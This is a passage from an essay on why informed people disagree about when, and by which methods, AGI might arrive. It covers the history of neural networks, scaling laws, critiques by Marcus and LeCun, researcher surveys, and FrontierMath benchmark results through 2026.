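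Most sceptics have an argument against only one particular method. Placzek showed that ordinary water would not work with natural uranium, and Szilard turned to graphite. Newcomb's arithmetic applied only to enlarged copies of a single design, though he believed it ruled out practical flying machines in general. As long as enthusiasts can think of another method, they can keep going, and sceptics cannot fully refute them.

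Some critics of AI have tried to find a more general argument. Fisher and Severini cite Searle's view that intelligence depends on biology, which the philosopher Colin McGinn shares. They also mention the frame problem, which is that an intelligent system has to know which facts matter in a given situation, and it is hard to see how anyone could write that down without an endless list of rules. Neither argument proves that AGI is impossible. The first depends on a disputed account of intelligence. Even if that account is right, it might not rule out AGI in the sense used here, which requires a machine to match what people can do, whether or not it truly understands anything. The frame problem is most serious for systems that follow written rules. Neural networks learn from examples which facts matter, though not always correctly.

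Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy think it is a simple mistake to be confident that something is impossible, because much of what AI does today would have seemed impossible a generation ago. Their argument suffers from the selection effect described in the previous section, because we forget most of the things that nobody managed to do.

Researchers can abandon an idea without proof that it is impossible. Most physicists, for example, gave up on cold fusion within months. The difficulty of proving a negative explains why a few enthusiasts can always hold out, but not why informed opinion as a whole would stay divided.

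### Beliefs about how technology develops

Fisher and Severini divide the people who argue about AI's future into two camps. The transformationalists largely assume that AI could soon reach AGI and change society. The sceptics, a more varied group, doubt that AI can or will meet these expectations.

Transformationalists and sceptics each hold strong and weak versions of their view. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that we could be surer of runaway technological progress than of how it would come about. Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think the change is likely if present trends continue and machines far more intelligent than people are feasible. Weak sceptics are willing to extrapolate long trends but expect them to level off. Strong sceptics doubt that anyone can say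 much about technology so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years.

A long argument between two of these writers shows how people who agree about the past can still disagree about the future. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks each technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but that new technologies keep taking over, so overall progress is exponential. Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks overall progress is an S-curve too. In the table below, one quantity doubles every year. The other starts at the same size and at first grows at almost the same rate, but has a ceiling of 1,000.

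| Year | Exponential growth | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the two curves differ by only 3%, and few historical statistics are accurate enough to detect that difference. Kurzweil and Modis can therefore accept the same data and disagree completely about the next decade. Kurzweil says he and Modis differ only over how long the curve will take to level off.

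Neither accelerating curves nor S-curves have been reliable for forecasting. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that by 2025 at the latest the pace of progress would look like "a straight line to infinity". In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use and got a ceiling of about 72% of the population, though he said the prediction was only notional. About 92% of Americans now use the internet.

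Economists also have reasons to expect a slowdown. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, a field has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep advancing at the same speed. Researchers who think this applies to AI will expect the next steps to take more effort than the last ones, while those who expect AI to take over the research will expect less.

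Sarma and colleagues suggest that AGI forecasting resembles what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigm field, whose members don't agree on what counts as evidence or which questions to ask. More data might not settle disputes in such a field, which may need a new idea that changes how everyone sees the problem. In nuclear physics in 1939, by contrast, Fermi and Szilard disagreed about whether fission released neutrons, but they agreed on what experiment would decide it, and the dispute was over in about a month.

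Fisher and Severini's conclusion that the main questions about AI's future are not open to scientific proof seems too strong. AI researchers' forecasts have generally moved earlier as the systems have improved, which we would not expect if the forecasts came only from beliefs about history. Sarma and colleagues also list observations that ought to change people's minds, such as whether larger models can handle unfamiliar kinds of problem. Fisher and Severini took many of their examples from writers who study centuries of history, or even the whole history of the universe. An engineer who doubts that a certain training method will work next year may have no view about history on that scale.

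### Reputation and funding

In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When students were with two actors who ignored it, only 10% reported it. Yudkowsky used this experiment to explain the title of his essay. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when they hear one because nobody will think them foolish. He expected that nothing short of AGI itself would make it equally safe to say that AGI was close.

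What researchers say in public may differ from what they believe. AI has been through several "winters", in which research slowed and funding fell sharply after people had promised too much, and researchers who remember them have a reason to sound cautious. Predicting that AGI is far away is also safer for their reputations, because they may never have to answer for being wrong, while a mistaken prediction that it is near makes them look foolish within a few years.

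Companies have the opposite incentive, because bold forecasts attract money and staff. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms investing the most often make the boldest claims about timing, so we can't treat their spending as independent support for those claims. A firm might also spend heavily without believing that AGI is close, because it fears what would happen if a competitor built it first.

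Yudkowsky once asked a conference panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, they tentatively suggested a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. Within months, researchers had raised the best Winograd score from 50–60% to about 70%. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel had no real model of future progress and had been saying what the audience wanted to hear.

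A kinder explanation is that his question takes time to answer, even for a researcher with an excellent model. She has to think of many unimpressive tasks, estimate the chance of each, and pick the least impressive one that still seems safe. She would also risk her reputation for little gain, since people would remember a wrong answer and forget a right one. The episode shows that the panel had not prepared short-term forecasts, but it is weak evidence that their long-term views were insincere.

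Incentives also don't explain private disagreements. Fermi gave his estimate of ten per cent in a conversation with two colleagues, with no audience or investors to please. Even when we know why somebody holds a view, we still have to find out whether it is true.

### Two researchers with the same evidence

These causes can keep researchers in disagreement even when they reason correctly. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a known method can produce AGI, and another thinks the chance is 60%. Their odds are 1:9 and 3:2. Then they both see a result that is twice as likely if the method can produce AGI as if it can't, so each should double their odds. The sceptic's odds rise to 2:9, or 18%, and the optimist's to 3:1, or 75%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 50 percentage points to 57.

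A demonstration is far stronger evidence. If nobody could build a controllable flying machine, there would be almost no chance of seeing a man bank and turn above a racecourse. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the sceptic goes from 10% to 99.1% and the optimist from 60% to 99.9%, so they nearly agree. A few people may still be unconvinced, because someone who started at one in a million would reach only about 0.1%.

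Enough weak evidence can have the same effect. Ten independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, together multiply the odds by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, which is slightly more than the demonstration does.

| Independent signs, each with a ratio of 2 | Sceptic | Optimist | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 60% | 50 |
| 1 | 18% | 75% | 57 |
| 2 | 31% | 86% | 55 |
| 5 | 78% | 98% | 20 |
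| 10 | 99.1% | 99.9% | 1 |

The signs have to be independent. If a company reports high scores on ten benchmarks, but questions from all ten leaked into its training data, the scores may count as only one sign, or none.

The two researchers also have to agree on how strong each sign is, and disputes about AI most often stall on this point. Suppose the sceptic thinks each success mainly shows the task was easy, as with chess, and gives it a ratio of only 1.1. After ten successes the optimist is at 99.9%, but the sceptic has reached only 22%. They have seen the same evidence but are further apart than when they started. For them to agree, someone would have to produce a result the sceptic cannot explain away, which is close to what "demonstration" means here.

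The insiders at Chicago shared a theory, so a measurement that convinced one of them usually convinced the others, and most had agreed before the pile ran.

### Agreement without a demonstration

Yudkowsky expected informed people to disagree about AGI until the last years or months before it arrives. There are two good reasons to think they might agree sooner.

A lack of visible progress is also evidence. Constantin made this point in her reply, adding that the evidence is weak. Suppose a sign that we expect to see before AGI had a 70% chance of appearing by now if AGI were less than ten years away, and a 40% chance if it were further off. The chances of not having seen it are then 30% and 60%, so its absence is half as likely if AGI is less than ten years away. Someone who had given AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years should lower that to about 11%. Enough missing signs would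 lead people to agree that AGI is far off.

In 2017 Constantin thought that one such sign was missing, because AI systems were very poor at applying what they had learned from one problem to another. She had no firm date for strong AI and did not dispute that there would be no fire alarm, but she was confident that nobody would build it within five to ten years using only ideas already in print. By the same reasoning, the sign would count in favour of AGI if it later appeared. The evidence on this weakness has since moved against her. Sarma and colleagues describe today's leading systems, unlike the narrow ones of the previous decade, as competent in programming, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, although they still make mistakes on unfamiliar problems.

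A steady trend can also make a capability predictable before anyone has it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals. The trend lasted for decades, and engineers came to expect chips that nobody yet knew how to make. Moore said the trend was partly self-fulfilling, because companies planned their research around it. But it still let informed people agree in advance on roughly what chips would be able to do.

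A trend can settle a dispute about feasibility only if it continues and measures what people are arguing about. Fermi's k met the second condition exactly, because physicists knew from theory that a chain reaction would sustain itself once k passed 1. AI researchers have several steady trends, including the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, but no accepted theory for determining what value of any of them would amount to AGI.

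## Disputes over which methods can produce advanced AI

The fourth premise of the historical argument is that the causes of dispute in other fields also operate in AI research. AI researchers have argued about neural networks for almost seventy years. For much of that time, both sides thought people could build intelligent machines but disagreed about how. Opinion is still divided in this way. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which 51% of AI researchers said that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, while 24% disagreed. In another survey published that year, 76% of those who answered doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. These results are compatible, because a researcher can expect AGI and still doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce it.

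### The perceptron

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, introduced the perceptron, a machine that learned from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Rosenblatt (1958) told readers of the laboratory's bulletin that they were about to witness the birth of a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the New York Times expected a computer that would one day "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The prediction reflected Rosenblatt's own claims. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* reports that he said people could build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line.

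His demonstration was more modest. In July 1958, a perceptron simulated on an IBM 704 computer learned in about fifty trials to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The purpose-built version, the Mark I, filled a room and sorted images with a grid of 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*.

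A perceptron's output unit adds up its weighted inputs, like a unit in a modern neural network, but it can only be on or off, and it switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. After each mistake, the training rule nudges the weights of the active inputs up or down. By 1962 mathematicians had proved that if any set of weights sorts all the examples correctly, this rule will find one. But some tasks have no such weights, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT worked out which tasks these are in their book *Perceptrons* (1969).

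The best-known example is exclusive-or, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the two weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. To compute exclusive-or, a single unit would have to satisfy four conditions:

1. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so 0 ≤ t.
2. With only the first input on, the unit must switch on, so w₁ > t.
3. With only the second input on, the unit must switch on, so w₂ > t.
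4. With both inputs on, the unit must stay off, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding conditions 2 and 3 gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts condition 4, so no weights can satisfy all the conditions, however long the training lasts.

Rosenblatt's machines were less limited than this, because they had a layer of fixed detectors between the sensors and the output unit. A detector wired to both inputs makes exclusive-or easy. Minsky and Papert's more serious results were about machines of this kind. They proved that such a machine can tell whether the number of lit points in an image is odd only if at least one detector is connected to every point. They also proved that for the machine to tell whether a figure is all in one piece, some detectors must be connected to more and more points as the image gets bigger. The fixed detectors would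 therefore have to compute much of what the machine was supposed to learn.

### How layers escape the theorem

Two units in a middle layer are enough to compute exclusive-or. One switches on if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, meaning at least one input is on. The other switches on if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, meaning both are on. The output unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and switches on if the result is more than 0.5.

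| First input | Second input | "At least one" unit | "Both" unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers already knew this in 1969, because Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of such units could compute any logical function. They lacked a good way to train the middle layer. When the output was wrong, they could not easily tell which middle units had caused the error, because each unit jumped straight from off to on, and a tiny change to one of its weights usually changed nothing. Later researchers replaced the jump with a smooth curve, so that every small change in a weight had a small effect on the output, which they could calculate by working backwards through the layers. Paul Werbos described this method, now called backpropagation, in 1974. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey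 Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986, with exclusive-or among their examples.

Minsky and Papert's theorem did not apply to networks with trainable middle layers, so it can't alone have killed neural network research for over a decade, as the popular story has it. They wrote that they expected the extension to more layers to be "sterile", but they called this an intuitive judgment and invited others to test it. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, argued in 1996 that the field was shrinking before their book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had failed to find a good training method for layered networks and moved on to signal processing. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute had turned to a robot that reasoned with symbols. The rival approach was to write down human knowledge as rules. In the 1970s, for example,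 researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then statements. Minsky and Papert gave people who already preferred this approach a respectable reason to stop funding neural networks.

Slow computers would have held the method back anyway. The network that changed researchers' minds in 2012 took roughly 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations to train. Rosenblatt's IBM 704 could do about 12,000 a second, so training the same network on it would have taken more than a million years.

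Minsky was optimistic about AI but doubted that neural networks could produce it. He had built a learning machine modelled on neurons in 1951, and in 1967 he predicted that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. His doubts were sound for the networks anyone could train in 1969, but he wrongly guessed that improved designs would fail too, much as Newcomb had with flying machines.

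### The 2012 image-recognition result

Neural networks had some success before most researchers took them seriously. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun designed networks that, by one estimate, were reading about a tenth of American cheques in the late 1990s. Computer vision researchers mostly kept hand-designing the features a program should look for, such as edges and corners. They could regard handwritten digits as an easy special case, just as Newcomb set aside Langley's 30-pound model.

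They changed their minds because of an annual contest called ImageNet. Entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then labelled new photographs whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. A program could make five guesses for each picture. In 2012 a network later known as AlexNet, built at Toronto by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, missed the right label 15.3% of the time. The runner-up missed it 26.2% of the time, about the same as the previous year's winner. AlexNet had eight layers of trainable weights, and its designers trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for computer games.

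Even then, some researchers were unconvinced. Ross Girshick, Jitendra Malik and two colleagues at Berkeley recalled that researchers at the contest's workshop argued over whether the result would carry over to the harder task of finding each object in a picture. The Berkeley group tried it and beat the previous best score by more than 30%. Within about two years, most of the field had switched to neural networks.

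This first case fits the historical argument well. Informed people disputed the method for decades, partial successes persuaded few of them, and a public result on a shared test then quickly settled the dispute. But the result settled only whether neural networks could learn to recognise objects, and no comparable test exists for general intelligence.

### What the scaling laws predict

The present dispute is about large language models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured how badly each one predicted the next token. The measure, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. When computation is spent as efficiently as possible, they found that

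loss ≈ (C₀ ÷ C)<sup>0.05</sup>

where C is the amount of computation and C₀ is a constant. The pattern held while C grew more than a millionfold. The exponent is small, so progress is steady but expensive. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup> times the computation, about a million. The table starts from an invented loss of 3, and turns each loss back into the typical probability that the model gives to the right token.

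| Computation, compared with the start | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 22% |

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, gave companies a way to forecast a language model's loss, or its error in predicting text, before training it. Previously, a company that spent ten times as much on a model couldn't reliably predict how much it would improve. Kaplan's team knew the loss had to level off eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They also recommended putting most extra computation into bigger networks, but that advice lasted only two years. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind got better results with about the same computation by training a network a quarter of the size of an earlier one on over four times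 as much text.

Scaling laws forecast a model's average prediction error, called the loss, but nobody can determine the model's abilities from that number. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and one wrong step ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 12%, of such problems. At 95% it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. Gradual improvement in accuracy on each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. To forecast that ability from the loss, one would have to know which steps the task requires and how accuracy on each kind of step changes with the loss. As with the other trends in AI, nobody knows what loss would correspond to AGI.

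### Marcus: patterns and rules

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. According to R&D World, he told the Royal Society in October 2025 that scaling laws were merely "empirical observations, like Moore's Law. And Moore's Law ran out". As evidence, he said that Meta's Llama 4 had fallen short of the scaling curve, and he called OpenAI's GPT-5 "just okay" after a three-year build-up.

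Disappointing products are weak evidence about a method, since a company can train a model badly. Marcus's older argument is about the method itself. In 1998 he described a small network trained to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it 1111, it typically answered 1110. A person shown the same examples would usually guess that the rule was "copy the number". The network's error follows from how it learns. The last output unit never had to switch on during training, so every adjustment pushed it towards 0. The last input was always 0, so the training rule never changed the weight attached to it.

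Marcus concluded that such networks learn patterns within the range of their examples, not rules that apply to any input. More data would extend that range, but it would still be limited. A model trained on most of what people have written would look general because few test questions fall outside its range, but it would fail unpredictably on those that do. He therefore wants hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with parts that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He also thinks specialised systems may be a better goal than AGI for now, and his favourite is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

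The copying example has the same weakness as the exclusive-or proof, because it concerns one simple design. Today's language models use attention, a mechanism that can copy a token from one place in the text to another, and they can repeat strings that nobody has written before. The wider claim is harder to dismiss, because when a model fails on an unfamiliar problem, its developers can add similar problems to the training data, and afterwards nobody can easily tell whether it has learned the rule or more of the pattern.

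### LeCun: compounding errors and thin data

LeCun, who had championed neural networks when they were unpopular, became the best-known critic of relying on language models. Before leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," according to Transformer.

One of his arguments is that errors accumulate because a language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model never corrects itself, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. With e at 1%, that is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that the model never corrects itself is doubtful. A model can check its work, find a mistake and start again, and developers have since improved accuracy by having models write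 far longer answers.

LeCun also argues that much of what people know about the physical world never gets written down. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If her eyes send her brain two million bytes a second, she has taken in about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. That is roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. In the robotics chapter of AAAI (2025), a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence makes the related point that a system that only watches typically learns correlations, while one that acts can test cause and effect.

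Driving shows how much faster people learn than machines. A writer for Transformer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a Florida driving licence, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the cars have had over 100,000 times as much practice on real roads. The comparison slightly understates the human's experience, because a sixteen-year-old has already spent years learning how objects and people move. Even so, the gap is very large, and scaling language models has not closed it. Whether AGI requires closing it depends on the definition. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there", but he was referring to intellectual tasks that people do on a computer.

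### What researchers believed, and what they thought others believed

In May and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP) on about 32 disputed statements. One was that, given computing power and data "that could come to exist this century", "scaled-up implementations of established existing ..." would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application" in NLP. Only 17% of those who took a side agreed.

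The organisers also asked respondents to guess how many of their colleagues would agree. The average guess was 47%, but only about one in six agreed, which made this the largest error in the survey. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of the newest large models did not reflect what most researchers thought. Respondents also underestimated support for the opposite view. Half thought explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% said the same of built-in assumptions designed by experts.

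The 17% figure may understate confidence in scaling, because someone who expected it to solve every important problem in the field except one would have had to disagree. In the same survey, 57% called recent work on large models a significant step towards AGI. The sample may also be unrepresentative. The 327 respondents in the target group were about 5% of the researchers who qualified. Americans made up 58% of the sample, compared with 35% of the main professional society, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

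The AAAI survey, published in March 2025, covered AI as a whole. According to its summary, 76% answered that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents to the survey, 67% worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America.

News reports made this result sound firmer than it was. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of 475 researchers rejected the scaling of large language models. But the survey asked about "current AI approaches", which is a broader phrase, and respondents could skip whole topics. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robotics. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76% is a percentage of roughly 150 to 260 people who chose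 to answer. They may also have meant different things by "current", because companies were changing their methods during the panel's work.

Almost 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that human-level reasoning would need at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel thought that existing systems were weak at long-term planning, could not learn continuously, and had no proper memory of past events.

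### Longer reasoning and FrontierMath

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Developers could now also use computation by training a model for longer on problems with checkable answers and by having it generate longer reasoning for each question. Other companies soon did the same.

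The effect is clearest in mathematics. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a benchmark called FrontierMath. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems, which can take experts weeks to solve, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4*. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them.

| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the problems |
|---|---|---|
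| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, January 2026 | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The January score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, the next from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and Claude's from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that days after its release, Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

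Changes to the problems account for part of the jump. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the organisation corrected 12 of the 50 problems in June 2026 and removed seven. A model that solved a faulty problem might have got no credit for it. But 31 of the original problems needed no change, and the best model at launch scored 5% on all 50, which is two or three problems. Even if those were all among the 31, the model had solved less than a tenth of them.

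A second reason for doubt is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. If leaked answers had helped, its models should have done better on those 28. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had withheld, though the samples are too small for the difference to mean much. Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, also reached 88%.

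The benchmark is still a narrow test, because a program checks only the final answer and a model can score without a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a harder test of 68 unsolved questions of the kind posed by Paul Erdős, which requires a complete proof or disproof that a computer can check. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose the questions. With a budget of $300 a problem, Astra solved two (3%), and the four other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom built the test because announcements of solved problems do not add up to a systematic study. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI published Astra's results on ten open problems, and one of its researchers, Noam Brown, acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).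 Astra's score of 3% is hardly a failure, since two proofs of open conjectures would have astonished most respondents to the 2022 survey.

### Why both camps claim to have been right

Proponents of scaling can argue that Astra is a neural network trained with vast amounts of data and computation, and that it does what sceptics said such networks would not do. At Astra's launch, Brockman suggested that people might look back on it as the model that marked the arrival of AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

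Sceptics can argue that predicting text was not enough on its own, because developers had to add reinforcement learning and tools. Reinforcement learning is closer to the trial and error that LeCun's allies had asked for. As for tools, a model working on FrontierMath can write and run Python programs, and Marcus argued in 2025 that language models that call ordinary code are hybrids of the kind he had recommended. Sutskever, who helped to build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, has called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says that the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

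Much of this disagreement is about what "scaling" means. The sceptics have a strong case if it means only training bigger models on more text, but their opponents have one if it means putting more computation into neural networks by any method that works. The 2022 statement about "established existing techniques" does not settle which side is right. Reinforcement learning was decades old by then, and researchers had already found that language models do better when they write out their steps, but nobody had combined the two on this scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pre-training (the initial training on text), reinforcement learning and alignment together, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

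In AI, therefore, disputes last partly because developers change a method while people are arguing about it but keep its name. When a result comes in, each side can describe the method that produced it as its own. This cause of dispute was less important in nuclear physics.

The two sides also weigh the evidence differently. Optimists think FrontierMath results show that models can reason. Sceptics may answer that mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can check the answers, and that success there is little evidence of ability in work that a computer can't check. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra had the highest score on Epoch's index for mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the one for software. This gives the sceptics only weak support, because software is also largely checkable.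 Results in law or management, where success is harder to score, would be a better test.

### Other methods that researchers were funding in 2026

LeCun has founded a company, AMI Labs, to build a world model, which predicts what will happen if a system takes a certain action. He thinks language models lack one. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses a scene into a summary, then predicts the next summary. The summary leaves out details such as the position of every leaf on a tree, which a program that predicts video pixel by pixel has to predict. A robot using one version of JEPA, built at Meta, moved objects it had never seen when commanded to. Transformer notes that this kind of planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

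Other start-ups are betting on reinforcement learning from the beginning, without human text to imitate. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the method, helped to invent a version in which the learner adjusts each prediction of future reward using the next one, so it can learn before the final outcome is known. His views do not fully support either camp. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argued that general methods which exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge, and supporters of scaling often cite it. He has since publicly thanked Marcus for his long campaign on the limits of language models. R&D World describes this as a reversal, but it may be a smaller change than that suggests. Sutton objects that language models imitate people instead of learning from experience, and "The Bitter Lesson" warned against the hand-designed structure that Marcus favours.

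The large AI companies are working on world models too. At the start of 2025, Google DeepMind announced a project to simulate the world. If one of these methods succeeds inside a system that also contains a language model, people will probably argue again over who was right.

### Predictions that failed

Enthusiasts have mostly been wrong about timing. In 1958 Rosenblatt expected a machine that could identify its surroundings to arrive soon, and Minsky later expected the problem of creating AI to be largely solved within a generation. Neither happened on time. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2021. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within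 three to six months. Six months later, programmers across the industry were still writing much more than 10% of it themselves.

Sceptics have more often erred by claiming that a method would never do some particular thing. Minsky and Papert expected work on multilayer neural networks to be fruitless. In January 2022, LeCun said that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object resting on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly. In March 2022, Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", shortly before some of the fastest progress in the field's history. He can reply that he was writing about reliability and understanding, and that models still make elementary mistakes. He also predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint people, and it did disappoint many at its launch.

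Forecasters with no method to defend also did badly. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's play-money market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* thought the best score by the end of the year would most likely be between 60% and 80%. They gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more, which Astra achieved within four months.

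## When an AI result counts as a demonstration

The historical argument assumes that a demonstration ends the dispute. AI researchers often produce results that no informed person denies, such as Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. But unlike Wilbur Wright's flights at Le Mans, these results usually show something narrower than what is in dispute, and people have to infer the rest.

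The inference is unreliable partly because, as Yudkowsky argued, the tasks that machines master first tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Suppose researchers name five tasks that seem equally hard and expect machines to master each in twenty years. They are right on average, but the true times are 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36 years. When a machine masters the easiest task in year 4, AI is progressing exactly as expected overall, although it seems to be moving five times as fast. The other four tasks will take another twenty years on average. The researchers have mostly learned that they misjudged one task. If machines had mastered three of the five by year 4, misjudgment would be a much less likely explanation for the early results.

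### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. It looked ahead through possible moves and replies, then scored the resulting positions with a formula of roughly 8,000 parts, covering features such as king safety. Engineers and grandmasters chose those features and adjusted much of the formula by hand. None of that work would have helped the machine play a game other than chess.

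The same approach did badly at Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a Go player about 250, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. It also required a good formula for scoring positions, which nobody could write for Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, whose Go program was one of the strongest, guessed that a computer might need ten more years to beat the best players.

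One of AlphaGo's neural networks learned to suggest promising Go moves by training on some 30 million positions from human games, and improved by playing against itself. Another learned to estimate which side would win. When the program searched ahead, it considered only moves that the first network rated as promising. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol by four games to one.

The match could not show whether DeepMind had found a general method or Go was easier than it looked. In 2017 DeepMind described AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and used one learning method to reach superhuman strength at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. This is good evidence that the method was more general than Deep Blue's. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because all three games have fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited free practice, and few jobs have any of these.

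### Moving the goalposts

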